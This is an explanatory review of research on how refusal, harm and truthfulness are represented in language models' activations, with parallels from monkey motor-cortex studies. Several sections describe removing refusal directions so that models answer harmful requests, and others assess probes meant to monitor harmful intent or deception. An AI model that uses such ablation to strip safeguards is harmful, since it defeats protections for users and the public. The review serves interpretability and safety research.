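Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. If refusal depended on a single direction in activation space, a monitor could watch that direction, but anyone with the model's weights could also weaken refusal by interfering with that direction. Some researchers have found that one direction is enough to control refusal. Others have found that refusal occupies up to five dimensions, or that even five directions don't control some kinds of refusal. Most of these results come from open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

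### One direction or a cone

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. They subtracted a model's average activation for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but not that it is the only one, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector, however many directions the model uses.

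In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to look for more refusal directions. Adding such a direction should increase refusal, and removing it should weaken refusal of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights, and every such sum should affect refusal. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest ones had less effect in cones with more dimensions, so five is not a sharp count.

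Perpendicular directions can affect each other because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They then found several directions that barely affected each other in any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together weakened refusal more than removing the original single direction did. They concluded that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

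One direction and a cone can both be correct descriptions of the same model. Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals, one for dangerous words and one for apparent intent, add up to more than 4. The signals have perpendicular directions, so removing one leaves the other unchanged. A harmful request sets both signals to 3, so the sum is 6 and the model refuses. Removing either signal lowers the sum to 3, and removing any positive mixture of the two directions lowers it to 3 or less, so the model stops refusing. Adding any such mixture raises the sum. The two directions therefore form a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though the decision to refuse depends on a single number, the sum.

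This model has two signals and one readout, and one direction is enough to control it. The evidence for cones and independent directions shows that several signals contribute to refusal, but not that the model makes the decision in several separate places.

### Counting directions by what they control

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and hardly improve it after that. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent. By this definition, the model with two signals has a steering dimensionality of 1.

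They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests. Different ways of choosing that direction gave different directions that controlled refusal similarly well, which fits a cone.

By contrast, even five directions didn't reliably control what they call refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse every request. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. They tested no larger sets, so we can't tell whether general refusal has a specific dimension above five, and perhaps no number of directions would control it.

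The two experiments also differ in more than the kind of refusal. For harmful requests, Wang and colleagues found the directions by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, before it had replied. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of a complete refusal with those at the end of a complete answer to the same harmless question. Activations at the end of a refusal may reflect the text just written more than the decision to refuse. Suppressing a general refusal also meant getting the model to ignore an explicit instruction, so part of the difficulty of suppressing it may come from how models follow instructions.

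*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests that treat the model as a person, and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to those for categories such as missing information.

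Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the main difference was in how it refused. Directions for incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion, while directions for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

In the main results for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts whichever direction the researchers added, so the directions could differ little in their effects. The results at lower strengths are more informative. The trade-off was also similar across directions at those strengths, although some non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

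When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests. This is what we would expect if separate signals for harmful, impossible and vague requests can each trigger a refusal, since removing one leaves the others in place. Tests that only add directions can miss this and make refusal look simpler than it is.

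Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. A small set of features appeared across the categories, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few of them.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models also refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to translate a violent sentence. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared this over-refusal with refusal of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of refusal, they counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among the refused prompts' activations. Over-refusal needed more components throughout the middle layers.

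The samples contained 48 over-refusals and 75 harmful refusals. Smaller samples tend to give lower counts, so the difference in sample size doesn't explain the result, but the mixture of tasks might. In the middle layers, activations clustered by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. All 48 over-refusals came from two tasks, while most of the harmful refusals were spread over three. Large gaps between clusters put much of the variance into a few components, so the mixture could affect the count even if the two kinds of refusal had the same geometry.

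Maskey and colleagues' explanation is that each over-refused prompt lies close to the answered prompts from the same task, rather than in a separate group, and that the small shift towards refusal differs between tasks. An intervention along the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 65% to 20%, but over-refusals only from 55% to 25%. An intervention designed for each task eliminated over-refusals, but also reduced refusals of harmful prompts to 30%.

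Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found a related contrast in the training gradients of Llama 2 7B, which describe how the model's weights should change to reduce its error on a training example. Gradients from harmful prompts were similar to each other and concentrated in a few directions, while those from over-refusal prompts were more dispersed.

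The target answers may explain much of this. The harmful examples all train the model to refuse, while the over-refusal examples each train it to give a different helpful answer. When Chen and colleagues paired the over-refusal prompts with refusals, the gradients became more similar to those from harmful prompts.

### Fifty-five probes and ten safe prompts

Harmfulness is a property of the request, while refusal is how the model responds. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 categories of harmful request, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. Each probe learned to tell 10 prompts in its category from 10 safe prompts, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. A probe has one weight per unit, so the 55 probes give 55 vectors in activation space.

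In every layer except the second-to-last, a single component held at least 95% of the energy of these vectors (the sum of their squared lengths). Shah and colleagues concluded that harmfulness occupies a low-rank subspace with one dominant direction.

The safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Shah and colleagues describe a single set of 10, which suggests that all 55 probes used the same prompts, though they don't say so. If so, anything unusual about those 10 prompts, such as their topics, length or phrasing, would affect every probe. The researchers also didn't subtract the average probe vector before computing the components, so whatever the probes had in common counted towards the 95%.

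For example, suppose each of the 55 vectors is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a private part of length 0.2, and the private parts are perpendicular to the common part and to each other. Each vector then has a squared length of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, for a total of 57.2. The largest component accounts for 55 + 0.04 = 55.04 of this, or 96%, and the other 54 account for 0.04 each. Subtracting the average vector removes the common part and leaves 54 equal components.

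| Measure | Without centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest component | 96% | 1.9% |
| Components needed for 95% | 1 | 52 |
| Participation ratio | 1.08 | 54 |

A share of 95% is therefore compatible with every category having its own direction. The common part also needn't represent harm. If someone trained 55 probes for harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against the same 10 prompts, those probes would have a common part too.

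Shah and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt that the common part represents only harm. They ran several probes on other text and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each. The weapons probe in layer 16 and the data-theft probe in layer 19 shared nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

The parts of the probe vectors that aren't shared may not mean much either. When the researchers grouped the vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader types of harm no better than chance. With only 10 harmful prompts per category, much of the difference between probes could be sampling error. So the example's 54 dimensions are no better an estimate of how many dimensions harmfulness occupies than the single dimension that Shah and colleagues reported.

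They also tested whether each category depended on a single direction by removing each probe's direction from the activations and training a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, and in Qwen2 7B it stayed at about 0.89. The difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore occupies more than one direction, even though the original probe vectors were nearly parallel.

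This doesn't show that the remaining directions represent harm. The accuracies were measured on held-out data, so they reflect more than the perfect fit to training data that Cover's result predicts for any labels. But each category's held-out data came from the same small collection of 20 prompts, so a probe could do well by learning the style of the two sources.

Accuracy was much lower on new data. Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one classifier and tested it on 100 harmful requests and 100 school mathematics problems from other datasets. Its average accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This should have been an easy test, because mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests. In the early and late layers, most of the classifier's errors were harmful requests labelled as safe.

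Steering Llama along the dominant direction reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2, the attack always succeeded, with or without steering. A direction can be useful for steering one model even if it isn't a complete or pure representation of harm.

A shared baseline also affects how we should read Joad and colleagues' cosine similarities, because ten of their 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations for two refusal categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions both start at the harmless corner, so they meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. We would therefore expect the typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 even if the refusal categories were no closer to each other than to the harmless prompts. Their steering results are better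 evidence that the categories have something in common.

### Why refusals may start in one direction

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal looks nearly one-dimensional partly because refusals tend to begin with the same words. Labunets took the last-token states for harmful prompts in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and subtracted the average state for benign ones. The resulting matrix had a stable rank of about 1 to 3.

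This calculation keeps the average difference between harmful and benign prompts, so a large shift common to all the harmful prompts is enough to produce a low value, even if those prompts differ from one another in many ways.

Training could create such a shift by teaching a model to begin every refusal with "I". Each training example changes the final activation in a way that makes "I" more likely, so all the examples push that activation in similar directions. More varied openings would push it in more directions.

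Labunets makes this precise with a matrix that has one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 for the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The stable rank of this matrix is

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. The stable rank of the activations won't match these values exactly, because the model's existing predictions and its other layers also shape the activations. But it should still rise as the openings become more varied.

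Labunets first tested this without changing the model. He kept the same 80 harmful prompts and increased the number of different openings from 1 to 16, and the stable rank of the gradients rose overall. The stable rank was also about twice as high in layer 7 as in layer 15, so the effect of varied openings extended back into the middle of the network.

Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 refusal openings. Labunets compared the copies when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Those trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction weakened their refusals less. The largest drop in the refusal rate from removing a direction, at any point in training, was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

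This is the most direct evidence that training data can change the geometry of refusal, because the questions stayed the same. But it comes from one small model and 40 questions. Labunets also estimated each direction on the same prompts used to test it, and didn't test removing several directions at once. More varied refusals could make one kind of interference less effective without making the model safe from others, and Labunets doesn't consider them a complete defence.

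### Definitions, prompts and models

The disagreement over whether refusal is one direction or a cone is mostly about definitions, because one direction can be enough to control refusal even when several signals contribute to it. It is still unclear how the directions found by different methods relate, so two studies that both report five dimensions might not have found the same five. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and planned further work on how they relate to those found by other methods.

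The choice of prompts explains much of the disagreement about categories of refusal and harm. Wang and colleagues derived their two kinds of refusal from different comparisons, and the dominant component that Shah and colleagues found may partly reflect 10 safe prompts. Neither result shows whether a model represents harm itself differently across categories.

Some differences seem to come from the models. Maskey and colleagues repeated their analysis on two more models, using a larger set of prompts and twelve tasks. For each model, they computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of that set of directions the best single direction could capture.

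| Model | Harmful refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |

One direction captured most of the harmful-refusal set in all three models. The gap between harmful refusal and over-refusal was large only in Llama, at about 33 percentage points, so the evidence that over-refusal needs more dimensions is much weaker for the other two. Sampling error could account for some of the smaller gaps, because the average shift from answered to over-refused prompts is short, and the same error changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

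The number of refusal dimensions may also depend on model size. Wollschläger and colleagues found that within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported refusal cones with more dimensions. They suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more distinct refusal directions. The residual stream has 1,536 units in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest current models may not have the same number of refusal dimensions as these small ones.

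Training may affect the number of refusal dimensions more than model size does. If Labunets is right, refusal could occupy different numbers of dimensions in two models of the same size because their developers worded the training refusals differently, even if both models judged the same requests to be harmful.

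## Can geometry predict what a model will do?

To count refusal directions by what they control, researchers have to change the model and observe the effect. Measured geometry would be more useful if they could use it to predict, from a model's activations, what the model will do or how it will respond to an intervention. Neuroscientists tried this kind of prediction first, and two monkey experiments published in 2014 gave one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

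### Activity that moves nothing

Motor cortex drives the muscles, but its neurons become active well before a movement starts, when the muscles barely respond. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues investigated why in *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014). They recorded from monkeys' motor cortex and dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. The monkeys could see where to reach but had to hold still until a go signal. During the wait, changes in different neurons' activity cancelled out in the combined signal to the muscles.

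If a muscle pulls in proportion to the summed firing rates of two neurons, its pull stays the same when one neuron speeds up by 10 spikes per second and the other slows down by 10. Kaufman and colleagues call such patterns output-null. They use output-potent for patterns that change the muscle's input.

Principal component analysis can't distinguish null directions from potent ones. If the two neurons' activity has a variance of 9 along the null direction and 1 along the potent one, the null direction is the first component and holds 90% of the variance. Removing the first component would not affect the muscle, but removing the second would paralyse it. Larger populations have many more null directions. If 100 neurons drive three muscles through weighted sums, at least 97 independent directions have no effect on any of the muscles.

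Whether a direction is silent depends on which brain area or model layer receives the activity. Kaufman and colleagues found evidence that the same mechanism also limits how much preparatory activity passes from premotor to motor cortex, so a pattern can affect one area and not another. Similarly, a direction may have no effect on one layer of a language model but affect a later one.

The biological explanation is disputed. The standard view was that preparatory activity is a weak version of movement activity that stays below a threshold. In the commentary *Cortical activity in the null space*, Lebedev (2017) argues that the newer null-space model appears to contradict some earlier results. In a part of the frontal cortex that controls eye movements, preparatory activity predicts the movement that follows, so the mechanism may not be general. Variance is limited as evidence whichever explanation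 is right, because any linear readout with fewer outputs than inputs has null directions.

Activity in null directions can still have a regular structure. *Constraints on neural redundancy* studied this with a brain-computer interface. The experimenters chose the formula that converted neural activity into cursor movement, so they knew exactly which patterns of activity had no effect on the cursor. They could predict the distribution of these patterns well from activity recorded under a different formula. Regular structure in activations is therefore not evidence that a particular readout uses it.

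### Learning inside and outside a subspace

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used a brain-computer interface to test whether geometry predicts what an animal can learn. Two monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets using 85 to 91 units recorded in motor cortex. Each day the experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers used factor analysis to find a ten-dimensional subspace that captured how the units normally varied together. They called it the intrinsic manifold, although it is flat, so its ten dimensions are an embedding dimension.
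2. They chose a plane within this subspace to control the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. The monkeys could use this mapping easily.
3. After 250 or 400 trials, they switched without warning to a new plane for up to 600 trials. The new plane lay either within the subspace or partly outside it.
4. They switched back to the original mapping for 200 trials.

A new plane within the subspace changed how the monkey's usual activity patterns moved the cursor, while a plane outside it required patterns that the units didn't normally produce. The monkeys generally regained good control in the 42 sessions with planes inside the subspace, but their performance stayed impaired in the 54 sessions with planes outside it. When the original mapping returned, performance was briefly worse only after planes inside the subspace, which also suggests that the monkeys hadn't learned the others.

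Sadtler and colleagues checked that the outside planes weren't harder for some other reason. Both kinds of plane caused the same initial loss of control, made similar angles with the original plane, and required similar changes in the tuning of single units. The monkeys' hands barely moved in either case.

This is good evidence that measured geometry can predict something new, because the researchers found the subspace before they introduced the new mapping. The prediction depended on where the mapping's plane lay rather than on the number of dimensions, since both kinds of new mapping used a plane and the researchers used a ten-dimensional subspace every day. The best-fitting number of dimensions varied from 4 to 16 between days, but the researchers thought they would probably have obtained similar results with another number in the near-optimal range.

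The result also applies only to learning over a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days might expand or rotate the subspace.

The two experiments are compatible. The directions with the most variance show which patterns a network readily produces, but not which of those patterns affect its output. To find that out, researchers must either know the readout, as they do with a brain-computer interface, or change the activity and observe the output.

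### A count on a curve

Both are possible in a language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compute the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

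The researchers averaged the model's activations after the second layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components held 95% of their variance. As in the head-direction example, the intrinsic dimension is one but the embedding dimension is about six. The 95% refers only to variation between counts, because averaging over many texts removes almost everything else. It therefore doesn't show that six components describe the whole layer.

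A linear probe doesn't reveal this structure. It explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, even though the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. Two problems with a straight line explain why the model doesn't use one.

The first is resolution. If 150 counts were spaced equally along a straight line, the ends would be 149 steps apart. The model would need either very large activations for high counts or steps so small that noise would blur neighbouring counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart without extending as far in any one direction.

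The second is comparison, which attention does by multiplying two vectors' matching coordinates and adding up the products. If the count and the line width were single numbers, a count of 46 and a width of 50 would give 2,300, and a count of 60 would give 3,000. The result would keep growing with the count and would not mark the end of the line.

If the counts and widths lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, the width of 50 is at 100 degrees and the count of 46 is at 92. An attention head that first rotates the counts by 8 degrees lines the two up, and the cosine of the angle between them reaches its maximum of 1. It falls to 0.98 for a count of 40 and 0.62 for a count of 20. Because the peak is so broad, the head can detect only roughly that four characters remain. With more dimensions, the curve can bend more sharply and the peak can be narrower.

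Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that work much like this. Before the transformation, the vectors for counts and line widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head aligned each count almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Several heads used different offsets, because any single head would fail to distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the edge.

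They tested in two ways whether the character count affects the model's line breaks. First, they removed the leading components from one early layer and, for comparison, removed random subspaces of the same size. Removing the leading components greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. Second, they took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for that count, and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

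These tests show that the subspace matters for line breaks and for little else. They are less direct evidence about the curve, because the first test removed the whole subspace and the second only moved between points on the curve. To show that the curve itself matters, a test would have to compare points on it with points off it.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations over the questions with that answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

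To steer the model from one answer to another, they replaced its activation with points along a path between the two averages. One path followed the curve, and the other was a straight line with the same endpoints.

Steering along the curved path moved the model's preferred answer through the days in order. Along the straight path, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single day. On average, the output probabilities on the straight path were about 2.8 times as far from those the model produces without steering as the probabilities on the curved path were.

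The geometry of a circle explains much of this. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre. Its midpoint is between 0.8 and 1.2 units from every day of the week, with Tuesday and Wednesday the closest, but not by much. The model rarely produces an activation like this midpoint on its own.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a natural sequence of output probabilities. They searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to follow the fitted curve. The paths they found were closer to the curve than straight lines were. For weekdays, the fit to the curved path (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, it was 0.47, compared with 0.24.

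Besides its shape, the curved path has the advantage of passing through the average activation for every answer in between, while the straight path uses only the averages at the two ends. A fairer baseline would connect the same averages with straight segments, from Monday's to Tuesday's to Wednesday's, which would use the same information without a smooth curve. The method also needs labels that put the answers in order, and the researchers used a known order to fit the curve instead of estimating a dimension.

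Smooth intermediate steps may matter less for safety, where the aim is often just to move a model from one behaviour to another. Nobody knows whether refusal has a natural sequence of intermediate states, like the days between Monday and Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy as concepts for future work.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) shows that the path taken between two sets of activations can affect a model's predictions. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with a similar mean and spread. They then tried to shift the mean of its predictions from 300 to 500 by moving its activations halfway along a straight line to those for 700. The mean moved, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Steering along a fitted curve kept the spread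 closer to its original value.

Because of the curvature, a linear probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 became less accurate as the test values moved further from that range. A family of probes, each trained for a different mean, worked well at every layer. Anyone who trains a safety probe on mild and moderate cases should therefore check it on severe ones, even if the underlying property is a single quantity.

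### Which behaviours can researchers steer?

Steering works well for some behaviours and poorly for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tests whether statistics of the activations predict how well a behaviour can be steered. The tests used six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, of which 26 were about personality traits, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety.

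They used half of each set to compute a steering vector, the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. On the other half, they added the vector at different strengths and measured how quickly the model's preference shifted towards the behaviour. The slope is the behaviour's steerability. They compared it with four statistics from the first half:

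- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the sum of the two groups' total variances.
- **Alignment:** the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of answers.
- **Manifold capacity:** the version that uses actual labels, 2/N*.
- **Intrinsic dimension:** the TwoNN estimate for the differences within pairs.

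| Statistic | Correlation with steerability in each model | All models, controlling for layer | All models, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Intrinsic dimension was the weakest predictor of steerability in every model. The correlation almost vanished after controlling for layer, so most of it probably arose because both dimension and steerability change with depth. Higher dimension went with better steering for truthfulness and safety but worse steering for personality traits.

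The best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio that doesn't depend on dimension. If two groups' averages are 4 units apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 4²/(8 + 8) = 1, whether that variance lies along one direction or a thousand.

The ratio may predict steerability partly because its numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. Unless the vectors are rescaled to the same length, a longer one moves the activations further at the same steering strength. But length can't be the whole explanation, because alignment ignores it and predicted steerability nearly as well.

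Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that both statistics show how accurately the steering vector captures the behaviour's true direction. They tested this on artificial activations where they knew the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the recovered direction, compared with 0.43 for manifold capacity and −0.42 for intrinsic dimension.

The experiment tested only one steering method on multiple-choice answers, so its results may not apply to longer replies. It also measured how strongly a behaviour responds to steering, whereas the steering dimensionality of refusal is the number of directions needed for control. Within those limits, a team that wants to know whether a steering vector will work should compute the signal-to-noise ratio first, and knowing the dimension would probably add little.

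### Local dimension and wrong answers

Researchers have also used dimension to predict whether an answer is true. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) proposed that wrong answers have a higher dimension than correct ones. They reasoned that truthful text is closer to natural language and therefore more structured, while an invented answer mixes human text from the prompt with the model's own patterns.

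The maximum-likelihood estimator estimates dimension separately at each point, so it can score a single answer. Yin and colleagues took the state at the last token of each answer and compared it with its 500 nearest neighbours among the answers to 2,000 questions. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an older model.

The reported figures are AUROCs, averaged over four question sets with no worked examples in the prompt. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

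| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension, corrected for uneven density | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Semantic entropy (how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.540 | 0.576 |

Local dimension did better than the trained classifier, even though the classifier had 3,000 labelled examples from each question set. Its advantage over semantic entropy was smaller and didn't always hold. On one question set, with the larger model and five worked examples in the prompt, semantic entropy scored 0.781 and local dimension scored 0.769.

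It is less clear what the score measures. The 500 neighbours are a quarter of the whole sample, so the estimate isn't very local. The estimate also rises when an activation is far from all its neighbours. A point with neighbours at distances of 5, 7, 8 and 10 has an estimated dimension of about 2.4. Moving it 20 units further from each of them, to distances of 25, 27, 28 and 30, raises the estimate to 8.4. An answer could therefore get a high score because it is unusually long, covers a rare topic or ends in an uncommon word, whether or not it is true.

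Length is a particular concern because Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. The usual form of the score penalizes extra words as well as missing ones. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the reply gets 0.29 and counts as wrong. With such labels, a measure that detects long answers will seem to detect false answers.

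*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length even when another language model judged them, so labels aren't the only reason that length matters. Simple length statistics often matched or beat more complex detection methods. The main comparison by Yin and colleagues covers entropy, the model's own judgement and a trained classifier, but not length, so it doesn't show that local dimension adds any information beyond a word count.

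A later paper, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), trains a small classifier on labelled answers to detect hallucinations, and uses TwoNN's estimate of dimension only to choose which layer the classifier reads. Choosing the layer with the highest entropy-based rank was unreliable, and so was choosing the one with the highest estimated dimension. Estimated dimension often has a second, higher peak near the output, which the researchers think reflects surface features of the text.

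They therefore choose the first peak, skipping any that is soon followed by a steady rise to a higher value. This rule consistently picked the best layer or one close to it. Measuring dimension is useful here because it avoids the need to train a classifier at every layer. But the evidence about whether an answer is true comes from the classifier, so the result doesn't confirm the earlier claim about local dimension.

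Wang and colleagues also found that every detection method they tried worked better with activations from the end of an answer's first sentence than with those from the end of the whole answer. They attribute this to repetition and drift late in the answer, which is another reason to suspect that scores taken at the last token partly depend on the answer's length.

### Malicious prompts and deception

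*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to prompts. It treats the tokens of a single prompt as points and estimates their dimension at each layer. A linear probe given only these estimates could distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones before the model replied. The probe was competitive with a similar one based on the model's uncertainty about the next token.

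Estimated dimension also correlated strongly with how poorly the model predicted the text, and shuffling the tokens raised the estimate. (Shuffling lowered the estimates of Cheng and colleagues, but each of their points was the last token of a different text.) The probe may therefore detect odd wording more than harmful intent. A calmly worded request for something dangerous would be a harder test. Prompt length could matter too, because a longer prompt supplies more points. To evaluate the probe as a monitor, the most useful comparison is with an ordinary probe trained on the activations themselves, using malicious and benign prompts matched for length, topic and vocabulary.

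Being wrong is also different from being deceptive. A model may say that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it never learned the right answer, or it may represent the right answer and say "Sydney" to mislead someone. Yin et al. and Wang et al. tested only whether answers were correct, so their results are not evidence that dimension can detect deception.

*D-Score* (2026) comes closer to this distinction. It defines one kind of hallucination as an unsupported claim that the model represents as unlikely to be true. Its score uses the ratio of the largest singular value of the model's activations to smaller ones, and this ratio is related to the activations' dimension. But a model can make a claim it represents as unlikely without aiming to deceive, for example when it is guessing.

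Steering a model's truthfulness doesn't reveal how many dimensions are involved. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used steering and erasure, and found that a direction associated with correct answers was causal and necessary. Only a third method, which uses interventions to search for the relevant subspace, put a limit on the number of dimensions.

A direct test of deception would compare the dimension of a model's activations when it gives the same false answer in two situations, one where it doesn't know the right answer and one where it has already shown that it knows the answer and then has a reason to conceal it. Because the wording would be identical, answer length and vocabulary couldn't explain a difference in dimension. The prompts would still differ, so researchers would also need honest answers given under the same incentive, to check that the dimension didn't change merely because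 the prompt mentioned a reason to lie.

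## How can a claim about dimension be tested?

An experiment's design can be enough to produce a low dimension. Researchers check for this with a null model, which is artificial or shuffled data that keeps some properties of the real data and removes the one being tested. If the null data have the same dimension as the real data, the measured dimension is not evidence for that property.

### Surrogate recordings

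Researchers expect neural activity to change smoothly over time, to be correlated across neurons, and to be similar under similar conditions. In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) asked whether these simple features alone could explain more striking patterns that others had found in whole populations.

Researchers can treat a recording as a three-way table of neurons, times and conditions, and compute the means and covariances across each of the three. They then draw surrogate recordings from the most random distribution with the same means and covariances, so the surrogates have no other structure. If the original analysis finds the same pattern in the surrogates, the means and covariances are enough to explain it.

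Ordinary shuffling can't provide this comparison. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling time points keeps the dimensionality of the data but destroys its smoothness, while shuffling conditions does the reverse.

Elsayed and Cunningham tested two published findings. In prefrontal cortex, weighted sums of neurons appeared to track a stimulus and a monkey's decision separately. The surrogates showed largely the same structure, so the simpler features were enough to explain it. In motor cortex, population activity follows rotating paths during a reach. These rotations were much weaker in the surrogates, so they needed another explanation.

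A pattern can also fail such a test because the sample is small. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used the same surrogates and found significant rotations in neural activity. The rotations were no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle or movement signals.

A null model can test a statistic only if its surrogate data don't preserve that statistic. Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates keep the covariance across neurons, so they have about the same spectrum and participation ratio as the real data and can't show whether a participation ratio of 3 is surprising. They can test a claim about intrinsic dimension, because the covariance doesn't determine it.

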